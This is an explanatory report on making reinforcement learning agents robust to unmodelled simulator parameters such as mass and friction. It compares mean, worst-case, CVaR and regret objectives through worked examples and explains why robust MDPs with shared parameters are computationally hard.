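# Robustness of reinforcement learning agents to unmodelled environment parameters

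## What are unmodelled environment parameters, and why can their values not be fixed in advance?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current condition, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number called the reward. For a robot learning to walk, the state might be its joint angles and velocities, the actions might be torques at the joints, and the reward might be forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. The agent picks actions using a rule called the policy, which today is usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. The agent learns by adjusting its policy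 to make the return as high as possible.

Reinforcement learning takes many episodes, and a physical robot would break or hurt someone long before it finished. Most robot learning therefore happens in a simulator, a program that approximates the physics and can run thousands of virtual robots at once. Someone has to specify how heavy the simulated robot's torso is, how slippery the floor is and how quickly the motors respond. These quantities are environment parameters, which affect how the environment responds but which the agent does not observe directly. A parameter is unmodelled when the training environment misrepresents its true value or the way it varies.

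### A family of decision processes

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) write it as six items, (S, A, P, r, γ, s₀). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and r is the reward function. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and s₀ describes how episodes start. The return is the sum of γᵗ·rₜ over the steps t of the episode. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

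P depends on friction and mass, because they determine what a given push does. An ordinary decision process has a single P, so their values are fixed. To represent uncertainty about them, *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) uses a family of processes with the same states and actions, each with its own parameter setting θ, which assigns a value to every parameter. For the simulated hopping robot in the paper, θ has four entries, and the parameter space Θ covers torso masses from 3 to 9, ground friction from 1.5 to 2.5, joint damping from 1 to 4 and joint inertia from 0.5 to 1.5. A policy π then has an expected return J(π, θ) for each setting instead of a single expected return.

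By convention, θ is hidden from the agent and stays constant during an episode. The agent may still be able to discover θ through interaction, as Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) note in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*. Treating θ as constant is a simplification, since batteries drain while robots walk. Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, study financial problems in which this assumption does real harm because market conditions shift during an episode.

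An error in θ matters only insofar as it reduces the policy's return. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, from the performance gap, which is the difference in return when the same policy runs in both. No simulator closes the reality gap completely, but none needs to if the remaining gap reduces the policy's return only slightly.

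### Three degrees of ignorance

In the mildest case, the simulator includes the parameter and the designers know its approximate value. A typical example is ground friction. Every walking simulator has a value for it, and the designers can train the agent across a plausible range around that value.

A worse case is a parameter that the simulator includes but training holds at one value. Rajeswaran and colleagues created this case deliberately. During training, they varied friction, damping and joint inertia from episode to episode but gave every simulated robot a torso mass of 6, and they changed the mass only in the test. Outside experiments, this probably happens more often by oversight than by decision, when a parameter keeps its default value because nobody expected it to matter.

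Finally, the simulator may have no such parameter. Aljalbout and colleagues give the battery as an example. Motor torque scales with the battery's voltage, which falls under load and also depends on the temperature and age of the cells. Simulators rarely include these effects, so a policy can come to rely on torques that the real motors cannot produce. Designers cannot solve this by widening a parameter's range, because the simulator has no parameter to vary. Pinto and colleagues considered it infeasible to list every way in which simulation and reality might differ, which suggests that simulators will always omit something.

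Leaving an effect out of a simulator often amounts to fixing it at zero, so a missing parameter is not always distinct from one that is present but never varied. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested baseline walking policies that had trained with randomly varied joint damping and joint friction. The test simulation added joint stiffness, a spring-like resistance that training had not covered. When commanded to walk at 0.8 metres per second, two of the policies collapsed and another stood still. Rajeswaran and colleagues use "unmodeled" for parameters that never varied in training, while Aljalbout and colleagues use it for effects, such as wear and heat, that simulators leave out or simplify.

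### Why the values stay uncertain

Measuring parameters beforehand helps, but it can still leave errors. *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) reports fitting three motor properties (friction loss, damping and armature, a form of inertia) to recordings of real motion. Fitting reduced the average drift between the simulated and real robots' positions from 1.13 metres with default values to 0.16 metres. On the real robot, a policy trained in the fitted simulator deviated by 27 degrees in rotation, compared with 109 degrees for one trained with the defaults. The remaining 16 centimetres of drift may come from errors in the three fitted values or from effects that those values cannot represent.

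Sometimes there is too little data to estimate a parameter precisely. Mueller and colleagues work on hedging (offsetting financial risk), where a simulator's parameters come from a limited market history. Suppose that a share's yearly returns vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. After 16 years of data, the standard error of the estimated average is 16/√16, or 4 points, so an estimate of 6% a year is compatible with a true average anywhere from about −2% to 14%. Training a policy on the 6% alone ignores this uncertainty.

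Even a precise measurement of one machine does not settle the value for the next. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, recorded a movement on one Franka Research 3 arm and sent the same commands to a second arm of the same model. The tracking error was 6.3 millimetres on the first arm and 32.6 millimetres on the second. A policy trained on the first arm to move a box from the floor to a desk succeeded in 98% of attempts on that arm and 18% on the second. The policy learned by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the discrepancy is in the hardware, so any policy that issues commands of this kind would face it. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026), a paper on learning across different robot bodies, attributes such variation within a single design to manufacturing tolerances, payloads, calibration, sensors and controller configurations.

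Machines also wear with use. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays video games by moving a real joystick. As they worked to make it durable, some screws came loose and the plastic gears inside the motors wore out. After the team replaced the gears with metal ones, the joystick wore out until they made the robot's movements gentler. Gradual changes like these presumably alter a command's effect well before a part fails outright.

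In other cases the machine stays the same and its surroundings change. Pinto and colleagues imagine a walking robot that trains on carpet and must later walk on ice. Even if the designers measured the carpet's friction perfectly, that value would be wrong on ice.

The last source of uncertainty is harder to see, because it survives any amount of data of the wrong kind: different settings can produce the same observations. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, describe a point mass that a force pushes against damping. Under fast, energetic motion, more mass with less damping gives nearly the same trajectory. They analyse the effect in a linear system, which in slightly changed notation reads

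xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + a·uₜ − c·vₜ + noise,

where x is the position, u the command, v the velocity, a the strength of the response to commands and c the damping. Suppose that someone has estimated the damping as ĉ, which is slightly wrong, and now fits a by least squares. The expected error in a is

(ĉ − c) · Σuₜvₜ / Σuₜ².

The more closely velocity and command move together, the more an error in the estimate of one parameter distorts the estimate of the other. In the extreme case where the velocity is always twice the command, the position changes by (a − 2c)·u at each step, so the data determine only a − 2c. The pairs a = 1.0, c = 0.1 and a = 1.2, c = 0.2 both give 0.8, and more recordings of the same motion would not separate them. On a new task where the velocity is only half the command, the two pairs predict changes of 0.95·u and 1.10·u, and a policy tuned to the wrong pair would misjudge every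 movement. An engineer can design a motion that tells the two parameters apart in a system this small, but Shin and colleagues point out that modern robot models have dozens of coupled parameters, each of which may need a different motion.

Stating a very wide range of values does not easily solve the problem. Lanier and colleagues observe that too wide a range makes the agent too cautious, while too narrow a range leaves it vulnerable to reasonable values outside that range.

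### Noise and false observations are different problems

Uncertainty about θ differs from ordinary randomness because a wrong parameter value causes errors in a consistent direction, while random noise varies from step to step and partly cancels. In the formulation of Rajeswaran and colleagues, transitions stay random even when θ is fixed, so the same push in the same state can lead to slightly different results. If each step carries an independent random error of about 1 millimetre and nothing corrects it, the total error after 100 steps is typically about 10 millimetres, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps. A constant error of 1 millimetre per step adds up to 100 millimetres. However, an agent can in principle detect a constant error and compensate for it, whereas it cannot predict independent noise.

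Tampering with observations is a separate problem, because an attacker who alters a camera image changes what the agent perceives but not the physics. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, separates shifts in observations, actions, dynamics and reward, and distinguishes random, adversarial and parametric versions of a shift. In this report, unmodelled parameters are mostly parametric shifts in the dynamics. These categories are useful for stating a problem but less useful for predicting which method will solve it. Across 273 test configurations, Chen and colleagues found that the kind of shift a method is meant to address did not reliably predict where it did well.

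### The single-mass hopper

A ten-year-old experiment by Rajeswaran and colleagues shows the problem most plainly. They used a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a plane and has four body parts and three joints. It receives reward for forward speed and for staying upright, and the episode ends when it falls. They trained each policy with trust region policy optimisation, a standard algorithm at the time, on a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9. Training ran for 150 rounds of 240 episodes, or 36,000 in all. They then tested each policy on robots with other torso masses.

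No single training mass produced a policy that worked across the range. The policies were unstable at even slightly different masses, and the hopper fell over when it tried to move forward. Training at the middle value was not enough either, so a policy trained on the best guess of the mass can still fail if that guess is somewhat wrong. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the failure to deep networks' ability to exploit any regularity in a simulator. A constant mass is such a regularity, and the fine details of a gait's timing and force can depend on it without lowering the return during training.

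A single policy trained on a spread of masses, with extra weight on the episodes that went badly, succeeded at hopping almost everywhere in the range. The brittleness therefore came from the training, rather than from a need for different policies at mass 3 and mass 9.

This is one simulated task and one algorithm, but the pattern has recurred. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a policy trained with PPO, a widely used successor to that algorithm, collapsed once mass, inertia, friction or torque left the range covered in training. By contrast, *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation* (2025) describes a simulated humanoid that trained with varying upper-arm masses and then coped with 50% changes in the masses of other body parts, including the torso. Unlike the hoppers, which trained with a single mass, the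 humanoid had trained with some variation in mass.

### Two copies of the same robot

The joystick robot of Javed and colleagues is a physical counterpart. Its agent watches a screen through a camera and learns directly on the hardware, without a simulator, so simulation error cannot explain any drop in performance. The team trained agents on six Atari games for six hours each and stored the resulting policies. They then ran every policy once on the robot and joystick where it had learned and once on a second, identically built set.

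All six policies scored worse on the second set, especially in games that depend on precise timing. In Pong, the agent still moved its paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. Javed and colleagues did not trace the loss to a particular parameter, and because they tested only one substitute body, the experiment cannot show how much such losses vary between robots. It does show that the differences left after a careful attempt to build the same machine twice can be large enough to matter. Performance improved in the two games where they let the agent keep learning on the new body.

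## Should a robust agent maximise its average, its worst case or something between?

One policy rarely beats another on every parameter setting. A fast gait may earn a higher return on dry floors, and a careful gait a higher return on ice. To choose between them, designers need a rule that turns each policy's returns across all settings into a single number. Research on robust reinforcement learning mostly uses four such rules, or objectives: the mean, the worst case, the conditional value at risk and the largest regret. Each can favour a different policy.

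### Four formulas

As before, J(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π under parameter setting θ. The mean requires a belief p(θ), which assigns a probability to each setting:

Mean(π) = Σ p(θ)·J(π, θ).

The sum runs over all settings and becomes an integral when θ varies continuously. Domain randomisation, which draws a new setting for each training episode, maximises this quantity for the distribution the designers sample from. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent example.

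The worst case requires no probabilities, only an uncertainty set U of settings that the designers want to guard against:

Worst(π) = the minimum of J(π, θ) over all θ in U.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes maximising the worst case as a game in which the designers choose a policy and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, chooses the environment in which that policy performs worst. The designers choose the policy whose worst-case performance is best.

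Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases. Grand-Clément gives a formula for any random return, and for parameter settings it becomes

CVaR(π) = the minimum of Σ q(θ)·J(π, θ) over all beliefs q with q(θ) ≤ p(θ)/α for every θ.

Here q is a distorted version of the designers' belief. With α = 0.1, an adversary may make any setting up to ten times as probable as the designers think, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. With α = 1, no distortion is possible, so CVaR equals the mean. As α approaches 0, the limit on q disappears and CVaR approaches the worst case, as *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) notes for a uniform belief.

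Regret compares a policy with the best that any policy could do in the same setting. If J*(θ) is that best return, then

MaxRegret(π) = the maximum of J*(θ) − J(π, θ) over all θ in U,

and the designers choose the policy with the smallest maximum. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, call this a policy's worst-case sub-optimality.

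### A robot on three floors

Suppose a warehouse robot will work on a floor that is dry with probability 0.90, wet with probability 0.08 and icy with probability 0.02. The designers have four policies to choose from and know each policy's expected return on each floor. The highest expected returns among the four are 100 on a dry floor, 60 on a wet one and 30 on ice.

| Policy | Dry | Wet | Icy | Mean | Worst 10% | Worst case | Largest regret |
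|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 20 | 0 | 91.6 | 16 | 0 | 40 |
| Steady | 85 | 45 | 15 | 80.4 | 39 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 80 | 60 | 10 | 77.0 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Cautious | 40 | 35 | 30 | 39.4 | 34 | 30 | 60 |

Moderate's mean return is 0.90 × 80 + 0.08 × 60 + 0.02 × 10 = 77.0. Wet and icy floors together make up the worst 10% of cases, so its CVaR is (0.08 × 60 + 0.02 × 10)/0.10 = 50. Its worst-case return is 10, on ice. Moderate falls short of the best policy by 20 on dry floors, 0 on wet ones and 20 on ice, so its largest regret is 20.

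Fast has the highest mean, Moderate the highest CVaR, Cautious the best worst case and Steady the smallest maximum regret. The numbers are contrived to produce this result, and in many real problems some of the objectives will lead to the same choice.

### Changing the probabilities or the floors

If the same robot moves to a loading yard where floors are dry, wet and icy with probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, Moderate has the highest mean, at 65 compared with 58 for Fast. The worst 10% of cases are now all on icy floors, so Cautious has the highest CVaR. The worst case and the regret do not change, because neither depends on the probabilities.

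Errors in the probabilities do not always matter. If ice stays at 2%, Fast keeps the highest mean until wet floors reach about 32%, four times the original estimate.

The ranking under CVaR also depends on the fraction α. With the original probabilities, Cautious is best for any α below 3.6%, Moderate between 3.6% and 27%, and Fast above 27%. Minimising the largest regret selects Steady, which is not best at any fraction, so this criterion is not simply a compromise between the mean and the worst case.

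The policy with the best worst case depends on which floors the designers include. If they rule out ice, Moderate has the best worst case, at 60, compared with 35 for Cautious. The best policies under the other three objectives stay the same. If the designers instead add an oil-covered floor on which every policy scores 0, all four policies have a worst case of 0, so the worst-case objective can't help to choose between them. Regret on that floor is also 0 for every policy, so Steady still has the smallest maximum regret.

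However, regret is sensitive to easy floors. Suppose the designers add rubber matting, on which Fast scores 150, Steady 105, Moderate 95 and Cautious 40. None of the worst-case scores change, but Steady now has a regret of 45 on the matting. Fast's largest regret is still the 40 on wet floors, so Fast becomes the choice.

### The mean and the belief behind it

Maximising the mean comes from Bayesian decision theory. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices under uncertainty meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had assigned probabilities to the possibilities and maximised expected utility. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe a corresponding approach in reinforcement learning, where the agent's designers keep a belief over models and update it with data from the real environment.

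Maximising the mean is easy to justify if the belief is right. A company that runs a thousand robots on floors in the stated proportions will get the highest total return by using Fast. Any other choice loses more return on common floors than it gains on rare ones, after weighting by probability.

The usual objection to maximising the average is that the belief may be wrong, or that the rare floors matter more than their probability implies. Lanier and colleagues accept the average as a goal where good average performance in training is known to carry over to the real environment, or where this can be checked. They consider it unacceptable in many applications where safety or regulation require good performance in rare conditions and validation is insufficient.

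A Bayesian can answer that the reward should include the harm. If a fall on ice destroys the robot, Fast's return there should be something like −1,000 instead of 0. Fast's mean then drops to 71.6, and Steady has the highest mean, at 80.4. This answer is correct, but it makes the choice depend heavily on the probability of ice. If ice has a probability of 1% and dry floors 91%, Fast is ahead again, with a mean of 82.6 to Steady's 81.1. Few designers could say with confidence whether a rare condition has a probability of 1% or 2%.

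Choosing a broad distribution to be safe makes learning harder, according to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*. It can also make the agent too cautious, as can too wide a range of values.

### The worst case and its boundary

The statistician Abraham Wald took a worst-case view of decisions under uncertainty by adapting John von Neumann's theory of two-player games, with Nature as the opponent, as *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* recounts. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compared various criteria for such games by the axioms they satisfy. Engineers took the same worst-case approach in robust control, the study of controllers that keep working when the model of the machine is wrong. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that robust control typically assumes no distribution over models and analyses the worst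 one.

In exchange, designers get a guarantee that Cautious has an expected return of at least 30 on every floor in the set, whatever the probabilities of those floors. This is valuable when nobody can estimate them, or when a single robot will only ever run on one unknown floor, so good results on other floors cannot compensate for failure there.

The guarantee covers only the settings inside U, and securing it often means accepting a much lower average return. In the warehouse, Cautious earns less than half of Fast's mean return in order to protect against a floor with a probability of 2%. Rigter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that worst-case policies can perform poorly in most of the possible scenarios. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion for problems where the rewards, rather than the physics, are uncertain.

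The more serious problem, as with the oil-covered floor, is that a single setting where no policy can succeed can make the worst-case objective useless. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore drops the requirement to succeed everywhere and seeks a policy that stays safe on the largest possible subset of settings.

Some of the caution of worst-case policies comes from an assumption made for mathematical convenience, not from the objective. Grand-Clément shows that for a general uncertainty set, even calculating the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The calculation becomes manageable under rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary can choose the environment's behaviour separately for each state. A real floor has roughly the same friction whether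 a robot is starting or braking, but under rectangularity the adversary could make it sticky for starting and slippery for braking. Rigter and colleagues point out that this assumption lets every parameter take its worst value at once, which makes worst-case policies even more conservative.

Memory can reduce how much return an agent gives up for a worst-case guarantee. In an example from Grand-Clément, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other always to nothing, but the agent does not know which is which. Without memory, the best it can do is choose at random every time, which gives a worst-case return of 2.37 with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent with memory can choose at random once, see what happens and then always use the better action, which raises the worst-case return to 4.29. An agent that knew the better action from the start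 would get 4.74. An agent that optimises for the worst case can therefore still benefit from learning about its environment.

### CVaR and the choice of fraction

Rajeswaran and colleagues call CVaR a "softer version" of the worst-case objective and see methods of this kind as a bridge between robust control and Bayesian reinforcement learning. CVaR limits the influence of very unlikely settings. If α = 0.1 and a setting has a probability of one in a million, the adversary can raise that probability to at most one in 100,000, so the setting cannot determine the policy unless its returns are extreme.

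Their experiments with the simulated hopper suggest that this protection need not lower the mean return much. When training used all episodes, the policy's mean return across a grid of test settings was 3,224, and its 10th percentile was 1,354. Training on the worst 10% of episodes lowered the mean by 5%, to 3,063, and more than doubled the 10th percentile, to 2,848. Training on the worst 5% instead reduced the mean to 2,889 and the 10th percentile to 2,633, while the 5th percentile rose only from 1,618 to 1,662. One possible reason is that each update then used only 12 of 240 episodes. These results are for one task, and another robot might need a different fraction.

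Like the mean, CVaR requires the designers to supply a distribution, but it also requires a fraction, α. There is little theory to guide the choice of α, even though changing it from 3% to 5% in the warehouse is enough to replace Cautious with Moderate. CVaR also only reweights the probabilities the designers supply, so if they give ice zero probability, no choice of α will protect against it.

The formula above ranks parameter settings by their expected return, but individual episodes can be ranked instead, in which case the worst 10% may include an unlucky episode on a dry floor. Ranking episodes gives some robustness even when training uses only the nominal model. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that maximising this episode-based version is equivalent to maximising the return against an adversary that can distort the transition probabilities by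 only a limited total amount over the whole episode. In Grand-Clément's formula, the factors by which the adversary raises the probabilities of successive transitions can multiply to at most 1/α. With α = 0.1, it could make one bad slip ten times as likely, or two slips about 3.2 times as likely each, but it could not introduce a slip that the nominal model treats as impossible.

### Regret and the best achievable return

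Minimising the largest regret, another criterion associated with Savage, needs no probabilities and does not penalise a policy for conditions that no policy could handle. Rigter and colleagues consider it suitable for medical decisions, where patients respond to treatment in ways the model does not capture and regulators must examine a fixed policy before use. Bayesian reinforcement learning would require a distribution over patients' responses and usually change the policy during treatment.

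Regret is hard to calculate because designers need J*(θ), the best achievable return, for every setting. In the warehouse it is the highest number in each column. For a real robot, finding it for even one setting means training a specialist policy, and training may not find the best one. Suppose the designers overestimate the best return on wet floors as 95 instead of 60. Steady's largest regret rises to 50 and Moderate's only to 35, so Moderate replaces Steady as the preferred policy, although no policy's actual return has changed. The same switch would occur if a new policy really did earn 95 on wet floors but performed too poorly on dry floors for anyone to use. Many people find it odd that an option nobody would choose can reverse the order of two others.

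An agent can also have low regret and still perform poorly. Steady's regret on ice is only 15, but its score of 15 is half of Cautious's 30. If the robot breaks whenever its return is below 20, only Cautious is acceptable. Lanier and colleagues point out that during training, an adversary that maximises regret selects the settings where better behaviour would help most, which are not necessarily the hardest. They consider regret useful for producing a broadly capable agent when there is no preference among tasks.

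### Which belief would justify the choice?

In the warehouse, each of the more cautious choices also has the highest mean under some other belief about the floors. Cautious has the highest mean if ice is certain. Moderate has the highest mean if floors are wet with probability 0.8 and icy with probability 0.2, which is the distorted belief in its CVaR calculation. Steady has the highest mean, but only by 56 to 55, if the probabilities of dry, wet and icy floors are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

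Designers can use this to question an objective before committing to it. Ice has a probability of about 2%, so acting as if it were certain is hard to defend unless a fall would do damage that the reward leaves out. Acting as if the floor were always wet or icy exaggerates less, and CVaR seems the most reasonable starting point for a robot whose designers have rough probabilities but do not trust them. The worst case makes more sense where physical knowledge sets a firm boundary, such as a maximum payload that the robot's gripper cannot exceed. Where nobody can defend either a distribution or a boundary, regret may be the best remaining option, but only if it is practical to estimate the best return in each setting.

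## Why can an agent not be trained on every parameter setting?

There are usually too many combinations of mass, friction, delay and other parameters to simulate them all, although training on every combination would ensure that the agent never met an unfamiliar one. Even with a short list of settings, finding the policy with the best worst-case performance can be computationally intractable. And no list of parameters includes everything that differs between the simulator and reality.

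### Counting the settings

Suppose a simulator has four uncertain parameters and the designers try ten values of each, which gives 10,000 settings. Running one 1,000-step episode in each setting takes 10 million steps, or 10 seconds at a million steps a second. With ten parameters there are 10 billion settings, and running one episode in each takes about 116 days.

Those 116 days cover only a single run of one fixed policy in each setting, with no learning. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained their hopping robot in 150 rounds, and each round changes how the policy performs in every setting. Running all 10 billion settings in every round would take about 48 years. Minimising regret requires a specialist policy for each setting. Training all the specialists for 36,000 episodes each, the number that every single-mass hopper received, would take more than 11,000 years.

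Each additional parameter multiplies the work by ten, so hardware that runs the simulator a thousand times faster can handle only three more parameters in the same time.

Designers could instead test only the lowest and highest value of each parameter. With d parameters, this means 2^d settings: 1,024 for ten parameters, about a million for twenty and more than a billion for thirty. Running one episode in each of the 1,024 settings takes about a second in total. These extreme settings are guaranteed to include the worst case if increasing any one parameter, with the others fixed, only raises or only lowers the return.

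Many physical systems do not behave this way. Suppose that a robot carries a load on a springy mount, and its gait shakes the load with a force of 10 newtons at a frequency ω of 10 radians per second. For a load of mass m, the size of the resulting swing is

10 / √((k − mω²)² + (cω)²) metres,

where k is the mount's stiffness, here 400 newtons per metre, and c is its damping, here 4 newton-seconds per metre. A 1-kilogram load swings by 3.3 centimetres and a 9-kilogram load by 2.0 centimetres, so the gait looks safe at both extremes. A 4-kilogram load swings by 25 centimetres, because the gait then matches the natural frequency of the mount.

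Ten evenly spaced masses would reveal most of this problem, since the largest swing among them is 19 centimetres. But with a quarter of the damping, the true peak would be 1 metre, while the largest swing at the same ten masses would be only 29 centimetres. How far designers can trust a grid therefore depends on how well they know what can happen between its points.

### What smoothness buys

That knowledge usually takes the form of a smoothness assumption, which limits how quickly the return can change. Rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that for any two settings θ and θ′

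|J(π, θ) − J(π, θ′)| ≤ L · D(θ, θ′),

where D(θ, θ′) is the largest difference between them in any one parameter and L is a known constant. Now divide each range into k equal parts and test the policy at the middle of each part. Every setting in the parameter space is within 1/(2k) of a tested setting, so no return anywhere can be more than L/(2k) below the lowest return in the tests. With L = 100 and k = 10, the margin is 5.

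With this assumption, a finite number of tests can cover infinitely many settings. Without it or a similar one, no finite number of tests could rule out a narrow dip in the return between two tested settings.

However, the number of tests is still k^d. To guarantee a margin of ε, the designers need k = L/(2ε), so they need (L/(2ε))^d tests. With ten parameters, reducing the margin from 5 to 2.5 multiplies the number of tests by 1,024. Placing the tests differently does not avoid this exponential growth. With a margin of 5, each test's guarantee covers a cube whose sides are a tenth of each parameter's range. That cube fills 1/10^d of the parameter space, so covering the whole space takes at least 10^d tests.

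L is also hard to know. The hopper's episode ends when it falls, so a slightly heavier torso can make an episode much shorter, and L would have to be very large to allow for this. L also depends on the policy, which changes throughout training.

If the return depends on only three of the ten parameters, 1,000 settings are enough, but the designers have to know which three. Drawing settings at random avoids the exponential growth, although it gives guarantees only about most settings, not the worst one.

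### The robust Markov decision process

Even when the set of parameter settings is small enough to list, or simple enough to describe with a formula, computing a good policy for it is still a problem. The standard mathematical model is the robust Markov decision process, which replaces the single transition function P of an ordinary decision process with an uncertainty set of transition functions and uses the worst-case objective. When the uncertainty comes from environment parameters, the set contains one transition function for each plausible θ.

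An ordinary decision process with a manageable number of states is easy to solve using the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ].

V(s) is the best expected return from state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An algorithm can start with any guess for V and repeatedly replace it with the right-hand side. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025), each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 sweeps reduce the error to a hundredth of its initial size. The algorithm never has to compare whole policies. Even if the agent never randomises, a problem with 100 states and two actions has about 10³⁰ policies.

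The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′) ].

Here 𝒫(s, a) contains the next-state probabilities that the adversary may choose after action a in state s. The equation assumes rectangularity because it takes a separate minimum for each state and action. Under that assumption, repeated sweeps converge as they do for an ordinary process.

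Each minimum can also be easy to compute. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) describes an uncertainty set in which the nominal model determines the next state with probability 1 − δ and the adversary picks it otherwise. The minimum is then 1 − δ times the nominal expected value, plus δ times the lowest value of any state. The algorithm needs no search over transition functions, but it plans for an adversary that can move the robot straight to the worst state, which no change in friction or mass would do. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that rectangularity rules out correlated changes in different states.

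### Why shared parameters make the problem hard

A shared parameter breaks the assumption, because the friction value that does the most damage in one state may help the robot in another. The adversary has to weigh these effects across the whole task, so minimizing separately in each state no longer gives the right answer. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that Bellman-type equations typically fail in such cases.

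Finding a nearly optimal policy can be hard even when all the possible models can be listed. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard for some finite uncertainty sets when the costs in different states depend on each other. The proof uses satisfiability, a well-known hard problem in which each of many variables must be made true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause might be "x₁ is true or x₃ is false". In essence, the agent's actions set the variables, and the agent incurs a penalty under each model in the uncertainty set if it violates that model's clause. A policy does well against every model only if it satisfies all the clauses. The difficulty lies in finding such a policy, since checking a proposed one against each model is quick.

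For continuous sets, even checking one policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves that this remains true when all the transition probabilities depend on a single shared vector of unknown factors. Earlier papers claimed that this model was tractable, but the claim needs extra assumptions that make the model equivalent to a rectangular one.

NP-hardness describes how the hardest cases grow, so some problems with shared parameters can still be manageable. If friction is the only unknown, for example, designers can check a given policy by scanning friction from low to high. Conversely, rectangularity does not make every problem easy. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen, 2026) considers the problem of deciding whether the best worst-case return reaches a given threshold. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also settle a long-standing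 open question about parity games, a type of two-player game on graphs.

### A crate and one value of friction

A small example shows how much assuming rectangularity can reduce an agent's reward. A robot has to push a crate so that it stops on a mark near the edge of a platform. Friction f is the same everywhere on the platform and lies between 0.2 and 0.8. In the first state the crate is at rest, and a push gets it moving with probability 1 − f. In the second state the crate is sliding, and it stops on the mark with probability f. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, with no discounting. The robot can instead call a person for help, which is worth 0.10.

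Pushing succeeds with probability f(1 − f). This probability is lowest in the range at f = 0.2 and f = 0.8, where it is 0.16. Since 0.16 is more than 0.10, a robot that maximises its worst case should push.

Under the robust Bellman equation, the adversary chooses f = 0.2 for the sliding crate, so this state has a value of 0.2. For the crate at rest, it chooses f = 0.8, so pushing has a value of (1 − 0.8) × 0.2 = 0.04. The robot therefore calls for help instead of pushing, even though no floor in the range has both frictions.

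The value of 0.04 is still a valid lower bound, because the adversary's options include every real floor. But the bound loosens in longer tasks. If the robot is rewarded only after placing three crates in a row, the true worst case is 0.16³, or about 0.004. The rectangular calculation gives 0.04³, which is 64 times lower.

### Keeping the links between transitions

Recent work retains some of this shared structure. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, starts from a parametric model, in which known formulas relate every transition probability to a few unknown numbers. In one example, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability of successful communication is a known weighted sum of the channels' reliabilities, θ₁ and θ₂.

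The method uses sampled transitions to calculate a confidence interval for each probability, then keeps only the parameter settings consistent with all the intervals. Suppose the data put 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ between 0.70 and 0.80 at one position, and 0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ between 0.40 and 0.50 at another. Adding these puts θ₁ + θ₂ between 1.10 and 1.30. At a third position, where the formula is 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂, communication must therefore succeed with probability between 0.55 and 0.65, even if the rover has never been there. A method that treated each transition separately would have to allow any probability from 0 to 1 there.

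Using the shared parameters gave much narrower ranges in the experiments. In a betting game with two parameters and 13,500 states, separate intervals from 100,000 sampled runs put the optimal policy's value between 14.4 and 65.3, while the shared parameters narrowed this to between 25.8 and 28.7. In the smallest rover problem, the range for the probability of meeting the mission's requirements shrank from 0–0.80 to 0.49–0.52.

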